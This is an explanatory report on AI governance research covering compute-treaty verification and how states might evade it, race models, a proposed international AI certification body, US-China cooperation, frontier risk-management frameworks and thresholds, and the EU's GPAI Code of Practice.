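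If all the chips are in one building, State B could put half of them on the secret run, which would then take 290 days, and report them as idle for lack of customers. The gateway would not detect the training, because no data would leave the building. Sensors that measure the chips' power use would probably detect it, since busy chips draw far more electricity than idle ones. Mauricio Baker, another of AIGI's doctoral students, and his co-authors include such sensors among more than 20 mechanisms in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025).

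Without the sensors, State B would still have to get the model out of the building. The 50,000 chips serving customers could leak up to 10 megabits a second in their answers. At that rate, a one-terabyte model would take about nine days to leak. State B could also use the model there and smuggle out only its most useful results, which would be even harder to notice.

State B could also build somewhere else. With 20,000 undeclared chips, the run would take almost two years. Each chip, with its server and cooling, would need about 1.4 kilowatts, so a single site would draw about 28 megawatts, and State A might notice it from satellite images or electricity data. Five sites of 4,000 chips would each draw less than 6 megawatts and be much easier to disguise as ordinary business premises.

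| How State B hides the run | Satellites and electricity data | Chip records and inspections | Power sensors on chips | Traffic hashes and repeated computations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splits it between declared sites | Miss | Miss | Miss | Probably catch |
| Uses chips it reports as idle | Miss | Miss | Probably catch | Miss the training, might catch the model leaving |
| Uses undeclared sites | Might catch | Might catch, if chips are missing from the records | Miss | Miss |

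No method in the table would detect every violation. Baker and his co-authors argue that a verification regime is only as robust as its weakest part, and a state that wants to cheat will look for that part first.

### Undeclared data centres

Secret sites are the weakest part of this example, and Cankaya and colleagues exclude them from their design. Harack and colleagues argue that chips are easier to track than they seem, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed to print the most advanced chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates their production. If states recorded chips from the factory onwards, they could compare the number made with the number declared. The number of chips left unaccounted for would limit the size of any secret project.

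This would work much better for future chips than for those already sold, which Reuel and colleagues noted are hard to trace after export. Nvidia shipped about 3.76 million data-centre chips in 2023, and the 20,000 in the example are about 0.5 per cent of that total. A state could also make chips in secret. A treaty could probably stop a rival from hiding a project on the scale of the largest laboratories, but not one a tenth of that size.

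### Better algorithms

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If the amount needed halves every year, State B could match its forbidden model without cheating after three years, because training would take only 6.25 × 10^25 operations, which is under the limit.

Harack and colleagues assumed that algorithms would improve quickly and that developers could spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. Their scheme doesn't depend on counting operations, because the neutral data centre has the real code, training data and model. A treaty could therefore ban certain training methods or require the model to pass safety tests. States could also lower the limit as algorithms improved.

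That answers the objection only for declared sites. As the limit falls, it covers more and smaller sites, and eventually powerful gaming chips in homes all over the world. Compute limits could therefore delay a particular capability, but probably couldn't enforce a permanent ban on it. The safety tests would also have the same weaknesses as other AI evaluations.

### Too slow to matter?

"A few years" is a long time in AI, and those years only begin once governments start serious work. Neither of the 2026 papers describes a working system. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Hardware AI Governance Lab* page, the lab's first design profile is expected in late 2026, with prototypes to follow.

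The usual reply is to prepare before there is a treaty. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) recommended developing affordable ways to inspect hardware that protect privacy. He also recommended building an incomplete system early, with the legal powers to close its gaps quickly once governments wanted to. Harack and colleagues note that engineers began developing equipment to check Soviet missiles years before the two sides signed the treaty that used it. In an emergency, states could start with inspectors, interviews and chip records, and add the gateways later.

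This is good advice, and following it would cost little compared with what states and companies spend on AI. But early preparation shortens only the engineering work, and verification also depends on political will. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, assumes substantial political will from the start, and Harack and colleagues accept that most AI computing will remain impossible to check without it. Two governments that wanted an agreement tomorrow could check where many of the large data centres were and what machines they contained, but they would have to trust each other about most of what those machines were doing.

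## What international rules and institutions have the researchers proposed?

Robert Trager and his co-authors have proposed a certification system for commercial AI, compared several arrangements for AI with military uses, and looked for subjects on which the United States and China could cooperate. Much of this work is based on a theory of why a state would take risks with a technology that could also harm its own people.

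### A race in which safety costs speed

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, modelled two states racing to build a powerful and dangerous technology, such as advanced AI or a new biological weapon. Each state has a research capability, x, which it can't change during the race. It chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 to 1. Safety slows it down, so its performance is

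k = x − s

The better performer is likelier to win, but luck matters too. The chance that state i beats state j is

P_i = e^(m·k_i) / (e^(m·k_i) + e^(m·k_j))

where m is the decisiveness of the race. If m is 0, the race is a coin toss. If m is very large, the better performer almost always wins.

The winner then uses the technology. It works with probability s, and otherwise it causes a disaster that hurts both states equally. A successful winner gets 1, and a disaster gives both sides 0. A loser whose rival succeeds gets 1 − η, where η is enmity, or how much a state minds losing. State i therefore expects

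s_i · P_i + (1 − η) · s_j · P_j

At the maximum enmity of 1, a state would as soon have a catastrophe as see its rival win.

### When does it help to know a rival's progress?

Suppose enmity is 0.8 and the better performer always wins. If the states know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If each state knows only its own capability, and all capabilities within some range are equally likely, the leader's safety level is its capability divided by 1 plus enmity.

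| Leader and laggard | Disaster risk if capabilities are secret | Disaster risk if capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.7 | 50% (safety = 0.9 / 1.8 = 0.5) | 75% (safety = 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25) |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 50% (safety = 0.9 / 1.8 = 0.5) | 0% (safety = 0.8 / 0.8 = 1) |

Openness is dangerous in the close race because the leader learns that its rival is right behind and cuts back on safety to stay in front. In the uneven race, the leader learns that it is far enough ahead to be careful without losing its lead.

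Whether secrecy or openness is safer on average depends on how unequal the competitors tend to be. If capabilities range from 0 to 1, the average risk is about 63% with secrecy and 59% with openness. If they range from 0 to 3, most races are much safer, but openness doubles the average risk, from 12% to about 24%. With secrecy, the danger comes from races between two weak states, which quickly become rare as the range widens. Close races, which are the danger with openness, become rare more slowly.

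When luck matters more, both sides are more careful, because cutting corners gives them less of an advantage. In a simulation with high enmity, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that openness became safer than secrecy once luck mattered enough (m below about 6).

They illustrate the model with cases from the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Honest disclosure might have prevented the build-up. But when the Soviet Union openly proved its progress by launching the Sputnik satellite, the United States was close behind and sped up its programme. These cases make the mechanism easier to believe but don't test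 it, since the paper offers only one example for each combination of secrecy and distance between rivals.

A state that is far behind may also be more dangerous than the model implies. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model by Eoghan Stafford, Trager and Allan Dafoe, a moderately hostile laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in Stafford's work a wider gap raises the risk when enmity is high. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental support for worrying about laggards, although people in an experiment have far less at stake than governments.

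In 2023 Emery-Xu and colleagues warned that hype about language models could make states cut corners needlessly, because experts thought human-level AI was decades away. AI has advanced much faster than those experts expected. A close and decisive race now looks more realistic, and revealing a breakthrough is most likely to do harm in that kind of race. The verification schemes that AIGI's researchers have designed should therefore show whether a rival is keeping to a limit while revealing as little as possible about its progress.

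### Certifying countries instead of companies

The states in the race model can't make binding promises to each other. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed a way to bind them that covers all AI except what states build for sensitive purposes such as defence and intelligence. Two of the 12 authors worked for Microsoft. The scheme has five steps:

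1. Governments agree on minimum standards and set up national regulators to apply them.
2. A new International AI Organization (IAIO) checks whether each country has put the standards into law and is able to enforce them. It certifies the country, not its companies.
3. Certified countries refuse to import products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries.
4. They also refuse to export advanced chips and other inputs to uncertified countries.
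5. A country has to write these trade rules into its own law to get a certificate.

The optional fifth step addresses a common weakness of treaties. A state that punishes a violator loses trade and goodwill, so each state would prefer that another do it. If national law already bans the trade, punishment happens by default, and a government has to make a political effort to avoid imposing it.

As an example of a standard, Trager and colleagues suggested that countries license AI companies, data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips, and any model trained with more than 10^24 operations. They expected regulators to adjust the 10^24 threshold as algorithms improved. It is a hundredth of the reporting threshold that the United States adopted later the same year.

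The IAIO would certify countries rather than companies, mainly to protect secrets. For example, an American regulator would inspect American laboratories, and the IAIO would inspect the regulator, so foreign officials would not need to see how the laboratories train their models. A country without the expertise to supervise its companies could ask the IAIO to do it.

Some secrets would still be hard to protect. If a laboratory found a way to train models with a tenth of the compute, the IAIO should lower its threshold, but telling it why could reveal the discovery to rivals. The laboratory's government could recommend a lower threshold without explaining, though other members would have less reason to agree.

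### Aviation, shipping and financial crime

Trager and colleagues borrowed the design from three existing bodies.

| | Aviation | Shipping | Financial crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | International Maritime Organization (IMO) | Financial Action Task Force (FATF) |
| What it checks | How well a state oversees its airlines and airports | Whether a state applies shipping standards | A state's laws against money laundering, and whether they work |
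| What happens to a state that fails | Other states can ban its airlines | Ports can delay, detain or turn away its ships | FATF puts it on a public "grey" or "black" list |

None of the three has its own police force. ICAO publishes its findings, and the United States, the EU and China decide which airlines may fly to their airports. An airline that wants access to those markets needs a competent regulator in its home country.

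Trager and colleagues note that civil aviation had 41 accidents in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, and 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. They also report that 76% of countries complied with FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. Neither comparison is strong evidence for the model, because aircraft have become safer for many reasons, including better engineering, and FATF's figure measures compliance, which may not reduce money laundering. Trager and colleagues accept that FATF's real effect is hard to assess. A study they cite of many kinds of treaty is more persuasive, because it found that treaties with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their aims.

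The import ban is the weak part of the comparison with aviation, and it is less practical than the ban on exporting chips. An aircraft has to land at an airport, where officials can see which country it comes from, but a customs officer can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car's brakes. Trager and colleagues recognise that software is harder to control than physical goods, and they expect export-control systems would have to adapt.

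World trade law probably wouldn't prevent either ban. It allows restrictions that protect safety or national security, provided they aren't protectionism in disguise.

### Would the United States and China join?

Losing access to the largest markets would be a serious threat to a small country with an AI industry, and help from the IAIO would make joining easier. The United States and China have much less to fear from exclusion because their domestic markets are huge.

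China would also get less in return than it might want. The United States already restricts its access to advanced chips, and Trager and colleagues say that certification would be necessary for receiving these exports but would not guarantee them. China would gain easier access to foreign markets for its AI products and a say in the standards. The United States would get some assurance that Chinese companies faced similar rules, but would have to let an international body judge the American regulator.

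The two do share some interests. Neither wants a terrorist group to use a powerful model, and both already make foreign airlines or crews meet ICAO's standards. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving seats on the IAIO's board for the countries with the most advanced AI, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear technology. This would make joining more attractive to both but less attractive to other countries.

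The rules would be very difficult to enforce against the United States or China, the two countries whose companies lead the field. If the IAIO withdrew China's certificate, every member would have to stop buying a wide range of Chinese goods, and few governments would be willing to. Trager and colleagues warn that if a few key markets left, other countries could drop the trade rules too. The scheme would probably work better against small and medium-sized countries.

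The authors wanted governments to start the process at a summit and settle the design within six months. They noted that 52 governments negotiated ICAO's founding convention in about a month in 1944. Those governments broadly agreed on what they wanted from aviation, however, and there is no such agreement on AI. As a fallback, a smaller group of friendly countries could begin alone and admit others later.

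### Three options for military AI

A government could escape certification by moving a dangerous project into its defence ministry. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) accept that trade-backed standards for civilian AI would not stop a military race. They consider three arrangements that might stop one.

The most familiar proposal is a non-proliferation regime called NPT+, after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A few powers would keep the most dangerous AI to themselves, agree on norms for its use, and share the benefits with everyone else, for instance by letting them use models over the internet. *The IAEA Solution*, a model by Stafford and Trager, describes a similar bargain in which the lagging state gives up one technology and the leading state shares other discoveries.

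NPT+ would be the easiest to start. Great powers like rules that preserve their lead, and a country that controls a vital input can impose export controls without other countries' agreement. NPT+ also needs fewer inspections, because tracking goods between countries is less intrusive than monitoring what happens inside them. But it would divide the world into countries that have the technology and countries that don't, and great powers are often tempted to overlook violations by their allies.

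The club's success would also depend on whether the advantage from building more powerful AI systems levels off. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each survive a first strike and retaliate, an extra warhead was worth little, and they could agree to limit their numbers. If a more powerful AI system always brings a large advantage, the members will keep racing each other.

Verifiable limits would also restrict the club's own members. States would cap the development of AI, and either they or an international agency would check for violations. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager found no clear case of great powers accepting such limits on a powerful military technology for which they had no substitute. Britain and the United States could give up biological weapons because they had nuclear ones. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification, and the Soviet Union flagrantly violated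 it. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with Moscow once missile defence began to look workable. The naval treaties of the 1920s are a partial exception, since they limited battleships when navies still considered them decisive. However, they covered the number and size of ships that everyone already knew how to build.

For limits to work, states have to find a violation and stop it before it changes the balance of power:

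time to detect + time to respond < time to break out

Suppose a secret project would take 12 months to give its owner a decisive lead. If inspectors need five months to find it and governments need another four to stop it, the treaty works with three months to spare. If better algorithms shorten the project to eight months, the treaty fails, because finding and stopping the project still takes nine. The treaty's limits also keep rivals close in capability, which is dangerous if the treaty collapses, because in the race model close rivals cut the most corners on safety.

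Under an international monopoly, a single body would control the most advanced AI on behalf of its members. The idea comes from the Acheson–Lilienthal report of 1946, in which American advisers concluded that inspections alone could not make nuclear energy safe. They wanted an international authority to control it from the uranium mines onwards, but the plan failed. An AI authority would control the supply of advanced chips. Inspectors would only have to check that nobody else had a very large number of them, which is simpler than finding out what each chip is doing.

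A monopoly would be extremely dangerous in the wrong hands. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager suggest that it might need digital keys from several powers before it could train a model. They also suggest putting its data centres where any great power could destroy them, a crude safeguard that doesn't require anyone to trust the software. AIGI has since developed more detailed proposals for multinational AI projects.

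The researchers say it is too soon to choose between the three. They also describe a fourth outcome, in which one country gets so far ahead that it can set the rules alone. American export controls on chips resemble the first part of NPT+, but they lack its norms of use and its promise to share the benefits, which gives excluded countries a strong reason to build their own chips.

### Which problems need international rules?

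International agreements are slow and expensive, so it makes sense to save them for problems that countries can't solve alone. Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, assessed nine policy areas in the governance of data, compute and models against four criteria:

- Cross-border externalities: one country's poor regulation harms people in others.
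- Regulatory arbitrage: companies can avoid a rule by moving.
- Uneven governance capacity: some governments lack the staff or expertise to regulate.
- Interoperability: national rules need to work together.

Dennis and colleagues found strong benefits from international action on compute providers. A developer turned away by a cloud company in one country can rent chips in another, and the resulting model could do damage anywhere. Small countries may struggle to supervise a foreign cloud company, and a company operating in 30 countries would be better off without 30 different reporting systems. A school's use of AI to mark homework would score much lower on the criteria, since a bad decision would mostly affect its own pupils.

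The criteria show where cooperation would be useful, but governments will not always agree to cooperate there. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, predict in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that there will be a set of overlapping institutions with different functions instead of one central body. That seems more likely than an IAIO with authority over the whole field, and Trager and colleagues also allow for several overlapping regimes.

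### Where the United States and China already agree

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for common ground in 44 American and Chinese documents. These included laws, official standards, company white papers and the papers that developers publish with new models. Bilingual researchers read the originals line by line and labelled each relevant passage with the risk or governance method it discussed. Two of them then separately rated the overlap on each subject as strong, moderate or weak, and settled disagreements by discussion.

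The overlap was at least moderate for every major category of risk except privacy, where it was weak. Both countries' documents show concern about unreliable systems and about users not knowing enough about the AI they deal with. They also support consulting a wide range of groups.

Some of this agreement may be only in wording. For example, Chinese rules from 2021 use "transparency" in the context of recommendation algorithms, while the term has a slightly different meaning in American standards. Siddiqui and colleagues did not calculate how consistently different researchers labelled the same passages, and about two-thirds of the documents were Chinese.

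American policy has also changed since the team collected the documents in April 2024. President Biden's executive order, an important source for the study, is no longer in force, and Vice-President JD Vance has said that the AI future "will not be won by hand-wringing about safety". Siddiqui and colleagues answer that much of American policy has continued under both Biden and Trump, including work on international standards and some willingness to talk to Beijing. The study can still help diplomats decide where to start talks, but it doesn't show that either country would accept a limit on its own AI.

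Joint statements about catastrophic risk go further. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes one from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of unofficial meetings between scientists. The scientists called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, but they don't control those budgets and so gave up little by agreeing.

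### Which safety research could rivals share?

Working together on safety could help a rival in other ways. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examined four areas of research and asked of each whether cooperation might:

- advance dangerous AI capabilities for everyone
- help the rival to catch up
- expose sensitive information
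- give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in shared infrastructure.

These risks vary a lot between kinds of research. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers began partly as safety work, but it also made models more useful. Testing whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon requires knowledge that governments want to keep secret. Bucknall and colleagues concluded that research on verification and shared protocols may be particularly suitable for cooperation. Verification is a sensible choice because a device that checks data-centre traffic doesn't make anyone's model more capable, and neither side will trust a device it hasn't studied.

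Rivals have shared technology of this kind before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Later in the Cold War, the two countries jointly tested methods for verifying nuclear agreements.

The paper's 22 authors reached this conclusion by judgement, not by experiment. Several of them, including Trager and Ben Harack, work on verification and may favour it for that reason. The paper compares only the risks of cooperation in each area, not the benefits, so an area with higher risks could still be worth more overall.

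American and Chinese researchers already cooperate much more than their governments do. They write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries, and in 2017 China overtook the UK as the main source of foreign co-authors for American work on AI safety. The two governments held one meeting dedicated to AI, in Geneva in May 2024. That November, their presidents agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

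### AI safety as a global public good

A public good is something that people can enjoy without paying for it and without leaving less for others, such as clean air. AIGI and its partners applied this idea to AI safety in their 2025 report, *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. The basic argument is that a country which prevents an AI catastrophe protects everyone but pays the whole cost itself, so each country spends less on safety than would be best for all of them together.

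An extension of the race model puts a number on this. Suppose the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, so that overall safety is a weighted average of the two states' choices, with weight γ on the winner's. When neither state knows its capability, each one's safety level is multiplied by

γ + (1 − γ)(1 − η)

With equal weights and enmity of 0.8, this comes to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. Each state chooses 40% less safety than it would if only the winner's choice mattered, unless it was already at the maximum. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager see a similar pattern in pollution. Countries have cut sulphur emissions far more than nitrogen oxide emissions, because a country keeps more of the benefit of cutting sulphur.

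The argument supports paying jointly for research that everyone can use. It applies less well to safety work that also improves a product, because companies have their own reasons to pay for that, and it doesn't apply to tests that would be dangerous to publish. It also doesn't address how governments should divide the cost, which is often the hardest part of providing a public good.

### Is all this unrealistic?

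Sceptics can point out that the United States and China are competing in AI, and that great powers rarely give up an advantage because researchers have proposed a fair institution. The US government uses export controls to hold China back. China did not join the governments' statement at the 2024 Seoul summit, although one of its leading AI companies signed the separate industry commitments. Governments can still agree on principles, as they did in the UN Human Rights Council's resolution of October 2026, but agreeing on principles doesn't stop anyone from building a more powerful model.

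But rivalry does not always make racing the best choice. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models companies whose progress creates a shared risk of disaster. When that risk is high compared with profits, each company would prefer to stop if, and only if, its rivals do. If the companies can't properly observe one another, they end up in a war of attrition, each carrying on while it waits for the others to give up. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

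A simplified calculation with that figure shows when this could happen. Let victory be worth 1, and defeat or disaster 0. If two evenly matched states race, each can expect 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425. A state that races while the other pauses can expect 0.85. What they do depends on v, the value each places on a joint pause:

- If v is below 0.425, both prefer to race.
- If v is between 0.425 and 0.85, both would gain from a pause, but each would be tempted to cheat. They need good verification.
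- If v is above 0.85, neither wants to race unless it thinks the other will. They need only enough information to reassure each other.

Agreement would be easier still if leaders thought a disaster was worse than defeat, as many people would, and harder if they thought the risk was small. At a risk of 2%, a state would be tempted to cheat unless it valued the pause at more than 0.98. A treaty may therefore depend more on whether Washington and Beijing both believe the danger is large than on whether they have good relations. Today's tests of AI models can't measure how large the danger is.

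## How should the risks of advanced models be measured and managed?

Engineers who build aircraft, medical devices and nuclear plants practise risk management. They work out what could go wrong, estimate how likely and how harmful it would be, and make changes until the remaining risk is low enough to accept. AIGI's researchers on best practices, led by Marta Ziosi, study how far AI developers can do the same.

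The routine usually has five steps. Suppose a developer wants to release a model that is good at writing code and persuasive emails.

1. Identify: the developer lists the ways the model could cause harm. For instance, criminals could use it for ransomware attacks, in which they lock a firm's files and demand payment.
2. Analyse: the developer estimates likelihood and severity. Without the model, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year on small firms, 2% succeed, and each success costs €200,000, for a total of €4 million. With the model, they would make 3,000 attempts and 3% would succeed, for a total of €18 million.
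3. Evaluate: the developer compares the extra €14 million with a limit it set beforehand, say €10 million, and finds the risk unacceptable.
4. Treat: the developer adds safeguards, such as filters that block requests for malware, and repeats the analysis. If criminals would now make 1,500 attempts and 2.2% would succeed, the total is €6.6 million. The extra €2.6 million is under the limit.
5. Monitor: after the release, the developer uses incident reports to check its estimates.

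*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) puts a planning step before these steps, in which the developer decides what the system is for and how much risk to accept. The order matters because a company that sets its limit after seeing the results can choose one its model already meets.

### Company frameworks and international standards

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a set level of danger. Twelve AI companies published one after the Seoul summit of May 2024, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025). International risk management standards are much older. Bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) write them by consensus, and industries like medical devices have used them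 for years.

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared standards with the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta, which were among the longest established.

| Step | Company frameworks | International standards |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Start from a short list of catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks | Describe how to search for risks, including their sources and the people they could affect |
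| Analyse | Rely mostly on tests of what the model can do; warning signs trigger deeper tests | Combine several methods to estimate likelihood and severity |
| Evaluate | Compare the model's capabilities with thresholds, usually described in words | Compare the estimated risk with criteria that the organisation has justified |
| Treat | Name specific safeguards, such as misuse filters and release in stages | Require a plan, reasons for it, and a check on the risk that remains |
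| Monitor | Sometimes include channels for reporting serious incidents | Require continual improvement of the whole system |

Frameworks and standards are broadly similar. Both make senior people responsible, set criteria for decisions, and provide for outside consultation and updates. But they sometimes use the same word differently. AI companies use "evaluation" to mean a test of a model, while ISO uses it to mean the later step of comparing a risk with the criteria.

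The standards lack detail about frontier AI. They were written for single-purpose systems, and ISO reviews each standard only every five years. General risk standards also rarely cover external testing of a model, which several frameworks include.

Most of the frameworks do not define risk or justify their thresholds, and they rarely connect a test score to the likelihood or severity of any harm. The last gap is probably the most serious, because if a company reports that its model solved 60% of a set of hacking problems, a reader can't tell whether to expect ten or ten thousand more successful attacks a year.

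Ziosi and colleagues recommend combining the structure of the standards with the specific measures in the frameworks. They compared only published documents, and note that companies may do some of the missing work internally.

### Tiers and thresholds

The €10 million limit in the example is a risk threshold because it refers to the probability and severity of harm. A capability threshold refers to what a model can do, such as breaking into a simulated company network without help. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, which are easier to test but don't account for how many criminals would use the model or how well their victims could defend themselves.

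Regulators can use several thresholds to divide risks into tiers. The British nuclear regulator, for example, treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between the two, operators must reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable. American aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flying.

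AI companies' risk tiers don't have numbers like these. Anthropic loosely modelled its "AI Safety Levels" on the American rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. OpenAI has "high" and "critical" levels, while Amazon has a single threshold for each kind of risk. Outsiders can't tell whether one company's level represents the same danger as another's. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Risk Tiers* (2025), these differences have left room for experiment but make it hard to compare companies or see the overall risk. The initiative brought together experts from government, industry and elsewhere to start work on a common standard, but they did not complete one.

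Many developers also measure only marginal risk, the risk a new model adds to a baseline. In the ransomware example, the developer could release the model because it added only €2.6 million to annual losses of €4 million. Suppose the next developer takes the new total of €6.6 million as its baseline and adds another €2.6 million, and three more developers do the same in turn. Every release stays well under the limit, but annual losses reach €17 million, nearly as much as the first model would have caused without safeguards. A fixed baseline shared by all companies would prevent this, but they have not agreed on one.

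### What experts think of thresholds

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked experts what kinds of threshold they wanted. GovAI, the OECD and AIGI produced the survey together. In autumn 2024 they invited 379 people, mostly from the OECD's network of AI experts, and 166 took part. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

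| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Training compute alone should not decide whether a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| There should be capability thresholds | 1.13 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics and others should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| There should be risk thresholds | 1.07 |
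| Training compute should help to pick out systems for closer scrutiny | 0.68 |
| There should be training-compute thresholds | 0.28 |
| Crossing a risk threshold should automatically rule out deployment | 0.00 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

Experts wanted risk thresholds but were split on whether to enforce them strictly, mainly because they did not trust the available methods of estimating risk (1.23). This seems reasonable, since a precise limit is of little use to a developer whose estimate could be wrong by a factor of a hundred. Having to make the estimate would at least expose the assumptions behind it.

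Training compute was the most divisive subject. People in the private sector tended to oppose using it to select systems for scrutiny (−0.17), while everyone else tended to support it (0.79). Companies would bear the cost of that scrutiny, which may explain part of the difference. But only about 25 participants said they worked in the private sector, so the private-sector figure is imprecise.

A public consultation with 45 participants gave similar results. Twenty-five called compute an imperfect proxy for risk, 26 wanted governments to combine it with other thresholds, and only three thought it was enough by itself.

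Schuett and colleagues did not ask survey respondents whether thresholds were a good idea, and they acknowledge that the survey may have implied thresholds were.

### Toby Ord on compute and the pace of progress

Heim and Koessler argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that training compute was the best available measure for deciding which general-purpose models deserve regulators' attention, because it correlates with capability and regulators can quantify it. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 operations to identify models that could cause large-scale harm.

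Toby Ord of AIGI argues that rules based on training compute become weaker as developers use more compute after training. A model can often solve harder problems if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts, and the compute this uses doesn't count towards the training total.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens (pieces of text). By a common rule of thumb, this takes

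6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations

which is just under the EU's threshold. Producing text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a 1,000-token answer needs 2 × 10^14 operations. A user who pays for a million tokens of reasoning uses a thousand times as much. The model may now be able to do something dangerous that it couldn't do in a short answer, but the regulator's figure for it has not changed.

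Ord's argument is strong against using training compute as the only test, which the survey's participants also opposed. It is weaker against using compute as a first filter, since a regulator can lower the threshold or add other criteria. Capability thresholds have a similar weakness, because evaluators may give a model less time, fewer attempts or worse tools than its users will later have, and so underestimate what it can do.

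In November 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative summarised Ord's essays on adding compute. Ord concluded that the compute used for the first stage of training, when a model learns from huge amounts of text, was growing more slowly than before. Developers had turned to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, but he thought the growth of compute there might soon level off too.

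Models continued to improve very quickly in 2026, especially in mathematics and programming. This doesn't directly refute Ord's forecast, which was about the growth of particular kinds of compute, because developers can also make progress through better algorithms or longer reasoning. But a government that had expected slower progress because of his forecast would have been badly unprepared. And if capabilities can rise quickly while training compute levels off, his criticism of compute thresholds becomes more important.

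### How the EU wrote its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. It places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The voluntary GPAI Code of Practice shows companies how to meet these duties, which are binding whether or not a company signs the code.

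The European Commission's AI Office led the drafting of the code of practice for general-purpose AI. Four working groups, each with its own chairs and vice-chairs, wrote a first draft in November 2024 and revised it after comments from companies, civil society and others. The groups covered transparency and copyright, the assessment of systemic risk, technical safeguards, and companies' internal governance. According to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the AI Act required a final version by 2 May 2025. The final version came out on 10 July.

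Ziosi was a vice-chair of the second group, on identifying and assessing systemic risk, and Matthias Samwald chaired it (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025, *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Another vice-chair, Nitarshan Rajkumar, a doctoral student at Cambridge, became a visiting fellow at AIGI during the drafting. Leonie Koessler, an AIGI affiliate and co-author of the paper on compute thresholds, joined the AI Office on secondment in 2024. AIGI described her work there as continuing her research on GPAI regulation and risk management.

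The Code's chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, lists four dangers that companies always have to manage: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation. A company has to set measurable thresholds for each systemic risk and explain how it uses them to decide whether to accept the risk.

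The Code also calls for a safety margin. A company should stop short of the point where the risk becomes unacceptable, because a model may improve after its assessment, testers may fail to draw out its full abilities, and users may get round its safeguards. Companies have to estimate the risk, either in numbers or with words such as "moderate". They also have to explain why they decided to release the model and, in certain circumstances, bring in independent assessors.

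### Who signed, and who enforces it

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the European companies Mistral and Aleph Alpha have signed the Code, according to the online encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show in other ways that it complies with the transparency and copyright rules. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) reports that Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code could harm AI innovation in Europe.

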